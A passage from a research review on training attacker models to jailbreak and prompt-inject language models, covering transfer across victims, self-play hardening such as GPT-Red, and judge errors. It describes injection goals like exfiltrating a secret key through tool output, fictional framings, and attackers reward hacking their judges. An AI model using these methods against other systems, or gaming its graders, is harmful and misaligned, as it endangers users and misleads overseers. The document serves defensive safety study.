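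Willingness to attack does not replace training either. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their trained attackers with models stripped of safety training, and found that the stripped models were not automatically good attackers. They conclude that an attacker has to learn how to exploit a victim's weaknesses. The cold-start results agree with this, since a small model that failed completely at first became effective after suitable training.

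### Prompt injections against current models

The tests described so far used jailbreaks, mostly against small open models. Yin and colleagues tested prompt injections on much newer models. They trained their attacker on three OpenAI models in order of robustness, ending with GPT-5.6-Terra, then ran it without further training on six models it had not trained on. One of these was a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained with SecOPD, a defence meant to withstand attackers that adapt. The table gives results on the AgentDyn benchmark, including separate ASR@10 figures for its three kinds of task. The attacker had trained only on the GitHub tasks.

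| Victim | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@10, GitHub | ASR@10, daily life | ASR@10, shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (training victim) | 18.3% | 45.0% | 58.3% | 45.0% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 97.0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 82.8% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 80.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 46.7% | 35.5% | 25.0% |
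| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 25.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The untrained attacker never succeeded on five of the six models, and its ASR@10 on the sixth, Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, was 0.2%. Practically all of the success in the table is therefore due to training on other victims. This is stronger evidence of general learning than a high score on a model that an untrained attacker can already jailbreak 43% of the time.

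The differences between rows do not show how well the attacker transferred to each model, because some models are easier to attack than others. The attacker succeeded more often on three of the unseen models than on Terra, the last model it trained against. Separating transfer from ease of attack would require training an attacker on each new model.

The separate columns show that a new victim combined with a new kind of task can be hard for the attacker. The attacker succeeded more often against GPT-6-Luna than against Terra on GitHub tasks (80.0% vs. 58.3%), but less than half as often on shopping tasks (15.0% vs. 31.7%). Against GLM-5.3-flash, it succeeded on 43.9% of GitHub tasks and almost never on shopping tasks, while against DeepSeek it succeeded on nearly every task. GPT-6-Luna would have looked much weaker than Terra in tests with only GitHub tasks, and much stronger in tests with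 only shopping tasks.

Changing the tasks without changing the victim also reduced success. Yin and colleagues tried the attacker on AgentDojo, an injection benchmark it had not trained on, with 629 cases in four settings. Against Terra, its ASR@10 was 29.9%, compared with 45.0% on AgentDyn. The rate ranged from 17.7% for office tasks to 91.4% for tasks on the messaging service Slack. An untrained attacker failed on every case. Because new tasks alone can lower success this much, tests of transfer between models should use the same tasks for each model.

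### Do attacks transfer better within a family?

Models from one developer often share training data and safety methods, so they might also share weaknesses. He and colleagues tested this on HarmBench. The attacker trained on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 70.7% of the time on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 67.3% on the 32-billion version and 64.2% on the 72-billion version. It succeeded only 43.2% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 45.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. He and colleagues take this as a sign that models in a family share some safety behaviour.

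The larger Qwen models may simply be easier to jailbreak than gpt-oss-20b and Llama. The untrained attacker did about twice as well on Qwen2.5-7B as on either of them, but the study doesn't report its score on the larger Qwen models. So the trained attacker's higher success within the Qwen family could come from learning a weakness the models share, or from the models being easier for any attacker to jailbreak.

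Other results from the same study count against a strong family effect. The attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b did better on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B (85.3%) than on OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b (75.5%) or GPT-4o (71.1%). The attacker trained on Google's Gemma 3 27B succeeded 68.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker trained on both gpt-oss-20b and Llama, but no Google model, reached 79.7% and 77.8% on the same two models. Both attackers trained without the refusal penalty, so the penalty does not explain the difference, but having two training victims might.

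In the prompt injection tests, attack success did not track which company made the model either. Yin and colleagues' attacker had trained only on OpenAI models, yet it did best on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. It did worst on GPT-5.6-Sol, from the same generation as Terra, with an ASR@10 of 7.3%. Across these tests, a model's robustness predicts an attacker's success much better than which company made it.

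Attacks transfer more reliably between very closely related models, and the closest case is the same model with different settings. Terra can reason more or less before it acts. The attacker trained at the medium setting had an ASR@10 of 48.4% at low, 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high. Extra reasoning made Terra slightly safer, but the attacker was still effective.

### Training further on a new victim

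Weak transfer can still provide a useful starting point for training. The untrained attacker never succeeded against Muse-Spark-1.2 on the GitHub tasks, so training it directly on that model would probably have stalled because there were no successes to reinforce. The attacker trained on Terra succeeded in 23.1% of single attempts on those tasks, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of successful examples. Yin and colleagues trained it further on Muse-Spark-1.2, again using only the GitHub tasks.

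| Attacker | Muse-Spark-1.2, ASR@1 | Muse-Spark-1.2, ASR@10 | Muse-Spark-1.3, ASR@1 | Muse-Spark-1.3, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained up to Terra | 14.2% | 35.5% | 6.7% | 22.0% |
| Trained further on Muse-Spark-1.2 | 61.9% | 82.3% | 45.4% | 73.9% |

After training on GitHub tasks, the new attacker reached an ASR@10 of 100% on them. What it learned about the new victim also helped on tasks it had not trained on. Its ASR@10 rose from 35.5% to 73.5% on daily-life tasks and from 25.0% to 74.4% on shopping tasks.

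These figures suggest that the attacker trained against Terra achieved only 23% of the possible gain in ASR@1 on Muse-Spark-1.2, and 43% in ASR@10. Its ASR@1 on Muse-Spark-1.2 was 14.2%, close to its 18.3% on Terra, but further training showed that at least 61.9% was possible. The estimate is rough because the later attacker had an extra stage of training and built on the earlier one. Still, it shows that a victim can seem about as robust as the last one just because the attacker hasn't learned its weaknesses yet.

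Meta says that Muse-Spark-1.3 resists prompt injection better than version 1.2. The attacker from Terra did succeed less often against it, with an ASR@10 of 22.0%, compared with 35.5% on version 1.2. But the other attacker kept most of the gain from its extra training on version 1.2. That training raised its ASR@1 by 47.7 points on version 1.2 and by 38.7 points on version 1.3, on which it had never trained. An update that makes a model more resistant to attackers trained elsewhere may therefore offer much less protection from one trained on the previous version.

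Yin and colleagues did not report how well the attacker performed on Terra or the other five models after it was trained on Muse-Spark-1.2. It may have learned to attack Muse while keeping the attacks that worked on Terra, or the new attacks may have replaced the old ones.

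## Does training against several victims, or changing ones, prevent overfitting?

An attacker trained on one fixed victim can overfit to that model's weaknesses. Researchers have tried to prevent this in three ways: training against a fixed set of victims, patching a single victim at intervals, and self-play, in which attacker and victim train simultaneously. Each can make an attacker less narrow, but most experiments measure how varied the attacks are or how robust the victim becomes, and few test the attacker on models from other developers.

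### What each design adds to the feedback

With several victims, the feedback shows whether an attack works on more than one model. RL-Hammer sends every attack to every victim and averages the results, which favours attack texts that work on all of them and should therefore still work when replayed on other models. GPT-Red faces one victim at a time and can test drafts on it, which favours learning how to find out what works on a given model, a skill that should help when the attacker is reused on a new one. If the set of victims is fixed, though, training stops rewarding the search for new attacks once a single attack beats every victim.

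Patching removes the reward for attacks already found. In the earlier example with two victims, an attacker trained only on A, with no drift penalty, uses only the private attack, which succeeds 5% of the time on B. If A's developer patches that weakness, the common attack becomes the best one left, and the attacker's success on B rises to 50%. But if A has ten private weaknesses and each patch closes one, the attacker switches to the common attack only after ten patches. All the feedback still comes from A, so it doesn't show which attacks would work on B.

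Self-play patches the victim continuously as the attacker trains. If the two models improve at about the same pace, the attacker keeps getting the mix of successes and failures it needs to learn. But the models can go in circles. The victim may forget an old defence while learning a new one, and the attacker may forget the attack that would have exploited the gap, so each can beat only the latest version of the other.

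### How GPT-Red's self-play works

OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues train it together with a collection of victims, and one round goes as follows:

1. The system draws a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and one victim from the collection.
2. It picks a place where the attacker may write, usually the output of one tool, and sets a goal, such as getting the victim to send a secret key to an outside address.
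3. The attacker drafts an attack, tests it on the victim, revises it and submits a final version. The system discards the test runs.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules, for instance that it fits the tool's output format. An attack that breaks them earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the final attack, and the victim continues its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the victim earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
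7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker's and victim's rewards in step 6 are usually not exact opposites. The victim loses reward if it abandons the user's task, even when it stops the attacker by ignoring the injection, so it cannot do well by refusing every task.

In the full-scale run, the victims included earlier OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5, but not GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red did not learn from GPT-5.6. OpenAI used the finished attacker to write injections for GPT-5.6's training, which hardened that model against GPT-Red.

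### What the smaller runs found

Wallace and colleagues studied the method in smaller runs on IH-Challenge, the dataset with the PIN task. The attacker started from an internal model without the usual refusals, and the victim from a smaller model in the GPT-5 series. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell when the victim learned to block a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker made blunt attempts to override the system message early in training and began imitating the victim's own reasoning only later.

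The researchers also saved the attacker and the victim at several points in training and tested each saved attacker against each saved victim. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking victims, including earlier victims. This is good evidence that the attacker was not just cycling through the same strategies. It is weaker evidence that the attacks transfer to other models, since all the victims were versions of one model from a single training run.

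Wallace and colleagues report that attackers trained without victim updates did well mainly on the victim they were trained against and worse on held-out ones. This comparison bears most directly on overfitting, but they mark the results as "not shown" and give no success rates.

Updating the victim does not seem to be enough by itself. OpenAI's preliminary self-play runs with one victim often collapsed, while the attacker trained against nine frozen victims found a variety of strategies. The number of victims may matter more for variety than whether they change, but OpenAI has published no experiment that varies the two separately.

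Training against a fixed victim can also produce an attacker that does well against other models. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker only against GPT-4.1, which never changed. In conversations of up to five turns, it succeeded on 91.0% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1, and on 82.0% to 88.5% against three held-out models. The untrained attacker had already reached 60% against GPT-4.1, and the held-out models were small, so the result does not contradict OpenAI's. But it shows that an attacker can succeed against new victims without self-play.

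### Patching one victim and resetting the attacker

In *Active Attacks*, Yun and colleagues alternate between attacking and patching the victim, by default for five rounds. In each round, the attacker trains against the victim, and the system stores every prompt that drew a harmful answer. The victim then writes refusals to those prompts and trains on them. The attacker is reset to its starting weights and trains against the patched victim, where its old attacks no longer earn much reward. A final attacker then learns to imitate the successful prompts from all rounds.

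The reset keeps the attacker from repeating the kind of attack it found last, but each new attacker starts without the skill the previous one learned. The method covers a broad range of attacks by pooling what several specialized attackers find, whereas GPT-Red trains one attacker to adapt.

The best-known result comes from *Active Attacks*, in which Yun and colleagues compared an attacker trained on a changing victim with the same kind of attacker trained on a fixed one. They used each attacker's prompts to harden a victim, then tested each attacker on the victim hardened against the other. The attacker trained on a changing victim succeeded 31.28% of the time and the fixed-victim attacker 0.07%, which the paper describes as an improvement of more than 400 times.

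That ratio exaggerates the difference, because it compares success on two different victims. Suppose a model has ten equally common weaknesses, and the first method finds seven while the second finds all ten. A victim hardened against the seven still fails against 30% of the second method's attacks, while a victim hardened against all ten blocks all of the first method's attacks. The ratio would be infinite, although the second method found only three more weaknesses. The experiment is good evidence that patching uncovers attacks that a fixed-victim attacker misses. It does not measure transfer between model families, because the test victims are hardened versions of the models under attack.

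Yun and colleagues also experimented with other model families, but they transferred the safety training instead of the attacks. They used prompts found on Qwen2.5-1.5B to train nine other models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, to refuse. These models then blocked an average of 98.6% of attacks from several red-teaming methods, compared with 76.6% after training on the fixed-victim attacker's prompts. The prompts are evidently good training material for other models, but this result doesn't show how often they would have broken those models before the training.

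The extra cost was small. Patching added 1 hour and 18 minutes to about 22.5 hours of attacker training, or 6%.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as both attacker and victim. Its method, Self-RedTeam, starts from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. As the attacker, the model rewrites a request to disguise it, and then, as the victim, it answers the rewritten request. A judge model scores the exchange, and whatever one role gains from the outcome, the other loses. In each role, the model first reasons in text that is hidden from the other role.

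The researchers motivate this design with a proof about an idealised game. The judge scores each response between −1 and 1, the victim wants a high score, the attacker wants a low one, and a plain refusal scores 0. The argument has four steps:

1. The victim can always refuse, so it can secure a score of 0 whatever the attacker does.
2. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The victim's average score there must be at least 0, because otherwise it would switch to refusing.
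3. If some attack scored below 0 against this victim, the attacker would do better by switching to that attack.
4. Since the attacker cannot do better, no attack scores below 0, and the judge rates the victim's response to every attack as safe.

The guarantee holds only if training reaches the equilibrium and the attacker can produce any possible text, and "safe" means only what the judge accepts. Real training falls well short of this. The trained victim still complied with 24.0% of adversarial harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, compared with 43.2% for a victim trained on a fixed set of attacks. Both victims had additional training on ordinary chat.

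Self-play also made the attacks 21.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed victim. The fixed-victim attacker kept returning to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when its assigned requests were unrelated, and it preserved the harmful or harmless intent of those requests only about half the time. The diversity results are averages over eight runs, but they come from one model family, and greater diversity does not show that the attacks work on other models.

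When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning but kept the self-play, attack diversity was the lowest of all the methods they compared. A changing victim gives the attacker a reason to explore, but the attacker apparently also needs a means of exploring.

### Lost diversity when both models train

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an attacker can also narrow during self-play, relying increasingly on a small set of framings. Their method, AdvGRPO, alternates every ten steps between training the attacker and training a separate victim model, a setup often called co-training. An entropy bonus like PISmith's helped slightly but was hard to tune. Another remedy kept the attacker's word choice unpredictable but didn't change its dominant strategy. Because an attacker can word the same trick in many ways, the researchers suggest rewarding new strategies instead.

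In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026), Tava tried to reproduce the loss of diversity with different models. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the victim was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and trained on the results with GRPO, then repeated both steps with new attacks. The victim then trained once to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answers it had given, and to keep answering harmless requests. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, giving 24 attacker updates and 12 victim updates per run.

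To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 requests kept out of training. A separate model converted the attacks to lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. With d as the average distance between two attacks on the same request, the measure is

diversity retained = (sum of d over requests, trained attacker) / (sum of d over requests, untrained attacker)

A value of 1 means that the trained attacker is as varied as it was at the start. Before training began, Tava defined a loss of diversity as a value below 0.75, with the whole 95% confidence interval also below 0.75, in an attacker that had become more successful. All three runs met this criterion at the final check:

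| Run | Diversity retained | Diversity retained, comparing attacks of similar length | Success on the original victim, before training | Success on the original victim, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% | 77% |

Diversity did not fall immediately. It first rose in two of the runs, and no run met the criterion after four or eight rounds. Over time, the attackers used more fictional and hypothetical framings, which rose from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The attackers did not always narrow to a single kind of attack, as the third run ended with four kinds in fairly regular use.

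The attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to look more alike on this measure. After an adjustment for length, diversity still fell, but the confidence intervals reached above 0.75. Tava decided to stop partly for budget reasons, but after interim results had fallen below the threshold, so the final results are less certain than the intervals suggest. More importantly, the study confirms that attacks can become less diverse while the victim trains, but without a comparison run against a frozen victim, it cannot show whether the victim's training caused that loss of diversity, slowed it or had no effect.

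The victim in this experiment may have changed too slowly to keep the attacker's attacks varied. The attacker's success rate in training, measured against the current victim, rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. When one attack keeps working, training puts little pressure on the attacker to find others. Slow change cannot be the whole explanation, because the victim in AdvGRPO did catch up and the attacks still became less varied.

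Tava's result is also compatible with that of Liu and colleagues, because an attacker can use different attacks for different requests and still repeat itself on each one. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed victim, and looked at attacks on many different requests. Tava looked at repeated attacks on the same request, and compared the trained attacker with the same attacker before training.

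### Does the hardened victim resist other attackers?

An attacker that uses a narrow range of attacks trains its victim against only that range. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared how victims that all started as Qwen2.5-7B handled attacks from outside the training loop. DAN is a collection of prompts that ask a model to act as if it had no restrictions. AdvGame, another method, also trains separate attacker and victim models, but it trains them on pairs of better and worse outputs. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

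| Training of the victim | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

Self-RedTeam halved the success of WildJailbreak attacks but hardly changed that of DAN prompts. With AdvGRPO, a larger attacker helped a lot on WildJailbreak but very little on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attacker's narrow range left the victim unprepared for other styles of jailbreak. AdvGame's better results show that training both models can protect against such prompts, though the methods differ in too many ways to tell why it did better.

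OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of unfamiliar attack. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's injections and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each type of task, and all coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. It also resisted all but one of the human-written injections from a 2025 public competition, and the researchers judged that one to be a grading error.

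OpenAI then had GPT-Red write new attacks on the model in an internal copy of that competition. GPT-Red could test drafts on GPT-5.6 before submitting, and its average success rate across attempts was below 4%. OpenAI reports in its announcement of GPT-Red that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of the direct injections GPT-Red writes. The failure rates thus range from 0.05% to nearly half, depending on which attacks OpenAI used, so no single figure describes the model's robustness.

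### Inside and outside attackers on GPT-5.6

Yin and colleagues' attacker, which has only 4 billion parameters, later broke two GPT-5.6 models far more often than GPT-Red did in OpenAI's exercise. The teams tested different things, so the results do not necessarily conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's paper does not name the variant used in its exercise, though the announcement credits Sol with the gains in robustness. OpenAI averages over attempts, so the comparable figure from Yin and colleagues is ASR@1.

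| Attacker | Victim | Test | Victim's reasoning setting | Success per attempt | Had the attacker trained on this victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | GPT-5.6, variant not named | Copy of the 2025 competition | About high | Below 4% | No |
| Yin and colleagues | Sol | AgentDyn | Medium | 2.9% | No |
| Yin and colleagues | Terra | AgentDyn | High | 17.6% | Yes |
| Yin and colleagues | Terra | AgentDyn | Medium | 18.3% | Yes |
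| Yin and colleagues | Terra | AgentDojo | Medium | 10.4% | Yes |
| Yin and colleagues | Luna | AgentDyn | Medium | 69.6% | Yes |
| Yin and colleagues | Luna | AgentDojo | Medium | 41.7% | Yes |

The reasoning setting explains almost none of the gap, since raising it from medium to high lowered the success rate on Terra by less than one percentage point. The benchmark matters more. Success on both Terra and Luna was roughly 40% lower on AgentDojo than on AgentDyn. Neither team ran its attacker on the other's test, and outsiders cannot easily do so because OpenAI has not released GPT-Red.

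The largest differences are between the variants. On Sol, the outside attacker's 2.9% is close to OpenAI's figure, so the attacker's success on Luna and Terra does not contradict OpenAI's result. It does show that the result for "GPT-5.6" should not be applied to the whole family. OpenAI does not explain in its paper or announcement how much of the hardening Luna and Terra received.

Timing is another possible explanation. GPT-Red finished its training before GPT-5.6 learned to resist it, and its weights did not change afterwards. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker on Luna and Terra after OpenAI had finished hardening them. A victim hardened against a particular attacker naturally looks strong when tested against that attacker again, even if the attacker can revise its drafts during the test.

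Sol has not yet been tested against an outside attacker trained on it, so the 2.9% figure measures only how well attacks learned on Terra transfer. Training on Terra raised the success rate of Yin and colleagues' attacker on that model's GitHub tasks from 1.9% to 29.2% of attempts. Without training on Sol, the same attacker succeeds there in 7.9% of attempts on the same tasks. Training on Sol might raise this rate considerably or might stall. Until someone tries it, a success rate below 4% applies only to two attackers that did not train on Sol, and an adversary with the budget for such training could do better.

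### Can the cycle sustain itself?

OpenAI argues that each more robust model gives the next attacker a better model to train against, and that this attacker's discoveries then make the following model more robust. Wallace and colleagues call this cycle a "flywheel". It has already repeated several times. OpenAI has trained its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red succeeded less often against each new release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6.

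There is good evidence that stronger attackers produce more robust victims. In OpenAI's smaller runs, victims trained against a self-play attacker became robust faster and ended up more robust than victims trained against attackers with frozen weights. A larger attacker also helped in AdvGRPO. The contribution of GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's robustness is harder to isolate because OpenAI has not published results for a version trained without them.

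There is less evidence for the other half of the cycle, in which more robust victims produce stronger attackers. Within one run, later attackers beat earlier victims more often. In Yin and colleagues' study, the training stage on Terra also made the attacker slightly better against Luna, an easier victim, though more training on any victim might have done the same. All these gains depended on the attacker succeeding often enough to learn.

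As victims improve, attacks succeed less often, which leaves the attacker less to learn from. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-Red's group size, but with groups of eight and a 4% success rate on every task, about 28% of groups would be informative, meaning they contain both a success and a failure. At a 0.05% success rate, only 0.4% would be, and the attacker would need an average of 2,000 attempts for each success. The victim's learning also slows, because it has almost no failures to correct.

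The victim can instead dominate at the start. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this happened quickly when neither model had prior adversarial training, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so they had to train the attacker first.

OpenAI can delay a stall by starting the next attacker from a more capable model and by keeping older victims in the collection, so that some attacks still succeed. But training against an easy victim may reinforce habits that fail on a hard one, as it did with GPT-4o-mini as the easy victim in Yin and colleagues' experiments. A stall is also difficult to interpret. In *Active Attacks*, the diversity of the attacks stopped growing after about five rounds, which could mean that the attacker had found nearly every kind of attack that works or that it could no longer find new ones.

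Another risk is that the attacker and victims have the same blind spots. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, and every victim that OpenAI names in its tests is an OpenAI model. If these models share a weakness that the attacker happens to try, self-play will expose it quickly, because the attack works on every victim. Attacks that GPT-5.5 would rarely write are a more serious problem. The attacker may never sample them, in which case the victims won't learn to resist them, even as the attacker's success rate falls. Adding more victims from the same laboratory does not solve this, because the attacker is still unlikely to try those attacks.

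The available results do not show how large such gaps are. Yin and colleagues' attacker, which started from an Alibaba model, found weaknesses in Luna and Terra that remained after OpenAI's hardening. This could be because GPT-Red missed them, or because these cheaper models are less capable or received less of the training. The attacker also worked on models from several other companies after training only on OpenAI's, so at least some of the weaknesses it exploited are not specific to OpenAI's models.

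Outside attacks can reveal weaknesses that self-play misses. OpenAI plans to run automated red teaming for jailbreaks throughout GPT-5.6's deployment, and to reproduce, fix and retest jailbreaks that others report. A stricter test of the cycle would give outside attackers a training budget against each new flagship model and check whether their success falls from one generation to the next. An early hint comes from Yin and colleagues' attacker, which succeeded in 21.4% of single attempts against GPT-6-Luna, compared with 69.6% against GPT-5.6-Luna, but it had trained only on the older model.

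## Does a higher attack score mean that a real weakness was found?

The attacker's reward comes from the judge, so training makes the attacker more likely to produce any text that the judge scores as a success, whether the victim complied or the judge made a mistake. An attacker can overfit to its judge, or to the rules of the test, just as it can overfit to one victim. This kind of reward hacking raises the attack success rate without exposing a weakness in any victim model.

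### How a judge's mistakes become attack success

Let s be the share of attacks that really succeed, t the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. The reported success rate is

reported rate = s·t + (1 − s)·f

Suppose an untrained attacker succeeds 20% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 5% of failures. The reported success rate is then 22%. If training raises the real rate to 75%, the reported rate rises to 69%. But the reported rate also reaches 69% if the real rate stays at 20% and the attacker learns to draw replies that fool the judge into accepting 64% of failures. A second judge with the original error rates that isn't fooled by those replies would report about 69% for the attacker that really improved, but only 22% for the one that learned to fool the first judge. Checking the first judge on ordinary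 replies before training would not reveal the problem, because it accepted only 5% of failures then.

Repeated attempts inflate the score even if the attacker never learns to exploit the judge. If f is 5% and the judge's mistakes are independent, a victim that never complies would still appear to fail on 40% of requests after ten attempts and on 64% after twenty. In practice, the mistakes probably cluster on certain requests, which would reduce the inflation.

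Judge errors distort training more when the victim is robust. GRPO gives rare successes a large weight, including attacks that the judge wrongly marks as successful. If no attack works on the victim, these false positives are the only successes the attacker can learn from, so an attacker that seems to have overcome a cold start may have learned only to exploit the judge's errors.

### Detectors that accept the wrong thing

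Before building their general-purpose attacker, Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers on one goal at a time, with a single garak detector supplying the reward. One goal was to get the victim to write malware, but the detector checked only whether the reply contained code, because no simple program can tell whether code is malicious. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script with some security purpose, and any code in the reply counted as a success. When the attacker's instructions included an example attack, it sometimes learned to repeat the example, which raised the score without finding anything new.

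Some attacks met the detector's criterion for success but did little harm. In a test of leaking personal data through a web link, the victim often put a placeholder in the link because the conversation contained no real personal data. The malware detector also missed some malicious code, because it had no patterns for languages such as PowerShell and had trouble recognising Python.

Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant reward hacking when they trained one attacker on 15 goals. For each goal, a large model had written five yes-or-no questions, which a judge model used to assess the replies. The researchers credit the detailed instructions and the variety of judging criteria. Having many goals probably helps because a trick that exploits one set of questions works on only a fraction of the tasks. But the researchers changed the number of goals and the type of judge together, so the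 effect of each is unknown.

The final test on the training goals used a larger judge model but kept the same questions. This would catch an attacker that exploited the smaller judge's mistakes, but not one that exploited a badly written question.

### Loopholes in the rules

Programs that check exact rules can have loopholes too. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, the system message bans emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The checking program records a violation, although a person might well say that ordinary Chinese text doesn't break the rule. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. A victim trained on them might learn to avoid Chinese instead of learning to resist manipulation.

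Another attack exposes a real weakness, but not the one the test was meant to find. The system message requires valid JSON, a strict data format, and the attacker asks for an object with at least 50 nested levels. If the victim miscounts the brackets and produces invalid JSON, the program correctly records a broken rule, even though the cause was a counting error rather than a wrong decision about whose instructions to follow.

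GPT-Red's training includes checks that give invalid attacks no reward. An attack may have to match a tool's output format or stay within a length limit. If the attacker replaces an image that the victim needs, the new image must preserve the information required for the user's task. For jailbreaks, filters also reject attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation. They also reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for something like a translation, because the reply would contain no new information for the user.

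These checks stop the attacker from inflating its score through its own text, but they do not correct errors in judging the victim's reply. For example, a request for an answer in Chinese is a valid user message, so it can pass the checks even if the reply is then misjudged. Wallace and colleagues consider the checks highly effective based on a qualitative assessment, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

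Reading the successful attacks is slower but more reliable. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with trained attackers, automated search and human red teamers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Against Meta-SecAlign, for instance, their search attack succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for a fixed set of attacks. They warn that model-based judges are open to reward hacking, and they checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none exploited the scoring. After such a check, a high score is good evidence of a real weakness. The true rate may be even higher, since checking the successes does not find successful attacks that the judge missed.

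### The same attackers under other judges

An easier safeguard is to score the attacks with a judge that was not used in training. He et al. trained their TRACE attackers on verdicts from the HarmBench classifier, a model built to recognise harmful replies, and used the same classifier for their main results. They then repeated the evaluation with LlamaGuard4, a safety classifier from Meta, and with GPT-4o.

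The table includes four other methods for comparison. TROJail and Siren are trained multi-turn attackers, Jailbreak-R1 is a trained attacker that sends single messages, and ActorAttack uses GPT-4o to plan a conversation. The figures are ASR@1, averaged over three victims and three sets of requests.

| Attacker | HarmBench classifier | LlamaGuard4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, trained on gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B | 87.1% | 86.0% | 77.7% |
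| TRACE, trained on the victim being tested | 85.0% | 81.5% | 80.7% |
| TROJail | 70.0% | 71.4% | 62.4% |
| Siren | 64.8% | 67.7% | 67.4% |
| ActorAttack | 36.6% | 38.3% | 41.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 25.8% | 23.8% | 36.3% |

The better TRACE attacker leads the best other method by 17 points under the training judge, 15 under LlamaGuard4 and 13 under GPT-4o. Overfitting to the training judge therefore cannot explain most of its lead.

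The ranking of the two TRACE attackers is less certain. The attacker trained on two victims scores higher under the first two judges but lower under GPT-4o, and the gaps are only two to five points. The second row also combines three attackers, each tested on the victim it was trained on and trained with a refusal penalty that the two-victim attacker lacked. The results do not establish that training on two victims produces a better attacker than training on one.

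Five of the 11 methods in the full comparison by He et al. score higher with GPT-4o as the judge, including three in the table above. He et al. say instead that every method scores lower under GPT-4o, because they applied a stricter standard that requires a reply to receive the highest harm rating and directly answer the original request. The higher scores mean that the judges must disagree about which replies are harmful, as well as about where to set the threshold.

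The mixed attacker's score fell by 9.4 points, the largest drop of any method, which would be expected if it had partly overfitted to the HarmBench classifier. However, AutoDAN-Turbo's score fell by 8.6 points, even though it collects strategies without training its attacker model. The drops also depend heavily on the victim. The mixed attacker's score fell by 18 points on Llama, 7 on gpt-oss-20b and less than 3 on Qwen. TROJail's score fell by 22 points on Llama and by less than one on each of the others.

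If the attacker had found a general way to fool the classifier, its results should have worsened on all three victims. Perhaps Llama often gives replies that sound harmful but do not fully answer the request, and the HarmBench classifier accepts these replies while GPT-4o rejects them. Training on Llama could then teach an attacker to seek out such replies, and the attacker would be overfitting to both the victim and the judge. People could test this by reading the Llama replies on which the judges disagree.

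### When the second judge is disputed

A held-out judge can also be wrong, and researchers may disagree about which judge to trust. Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, left out GPT-4o's verdicts because they thought it often labelled successful attacks as safe. In their example, the victim model answered a request about stealing a car with a plan for researching vehicle theft by defining the scope, gathering data and analysing it. The quoted reply would not help a thief, so GPT-4o seems right to have labelled it safe.

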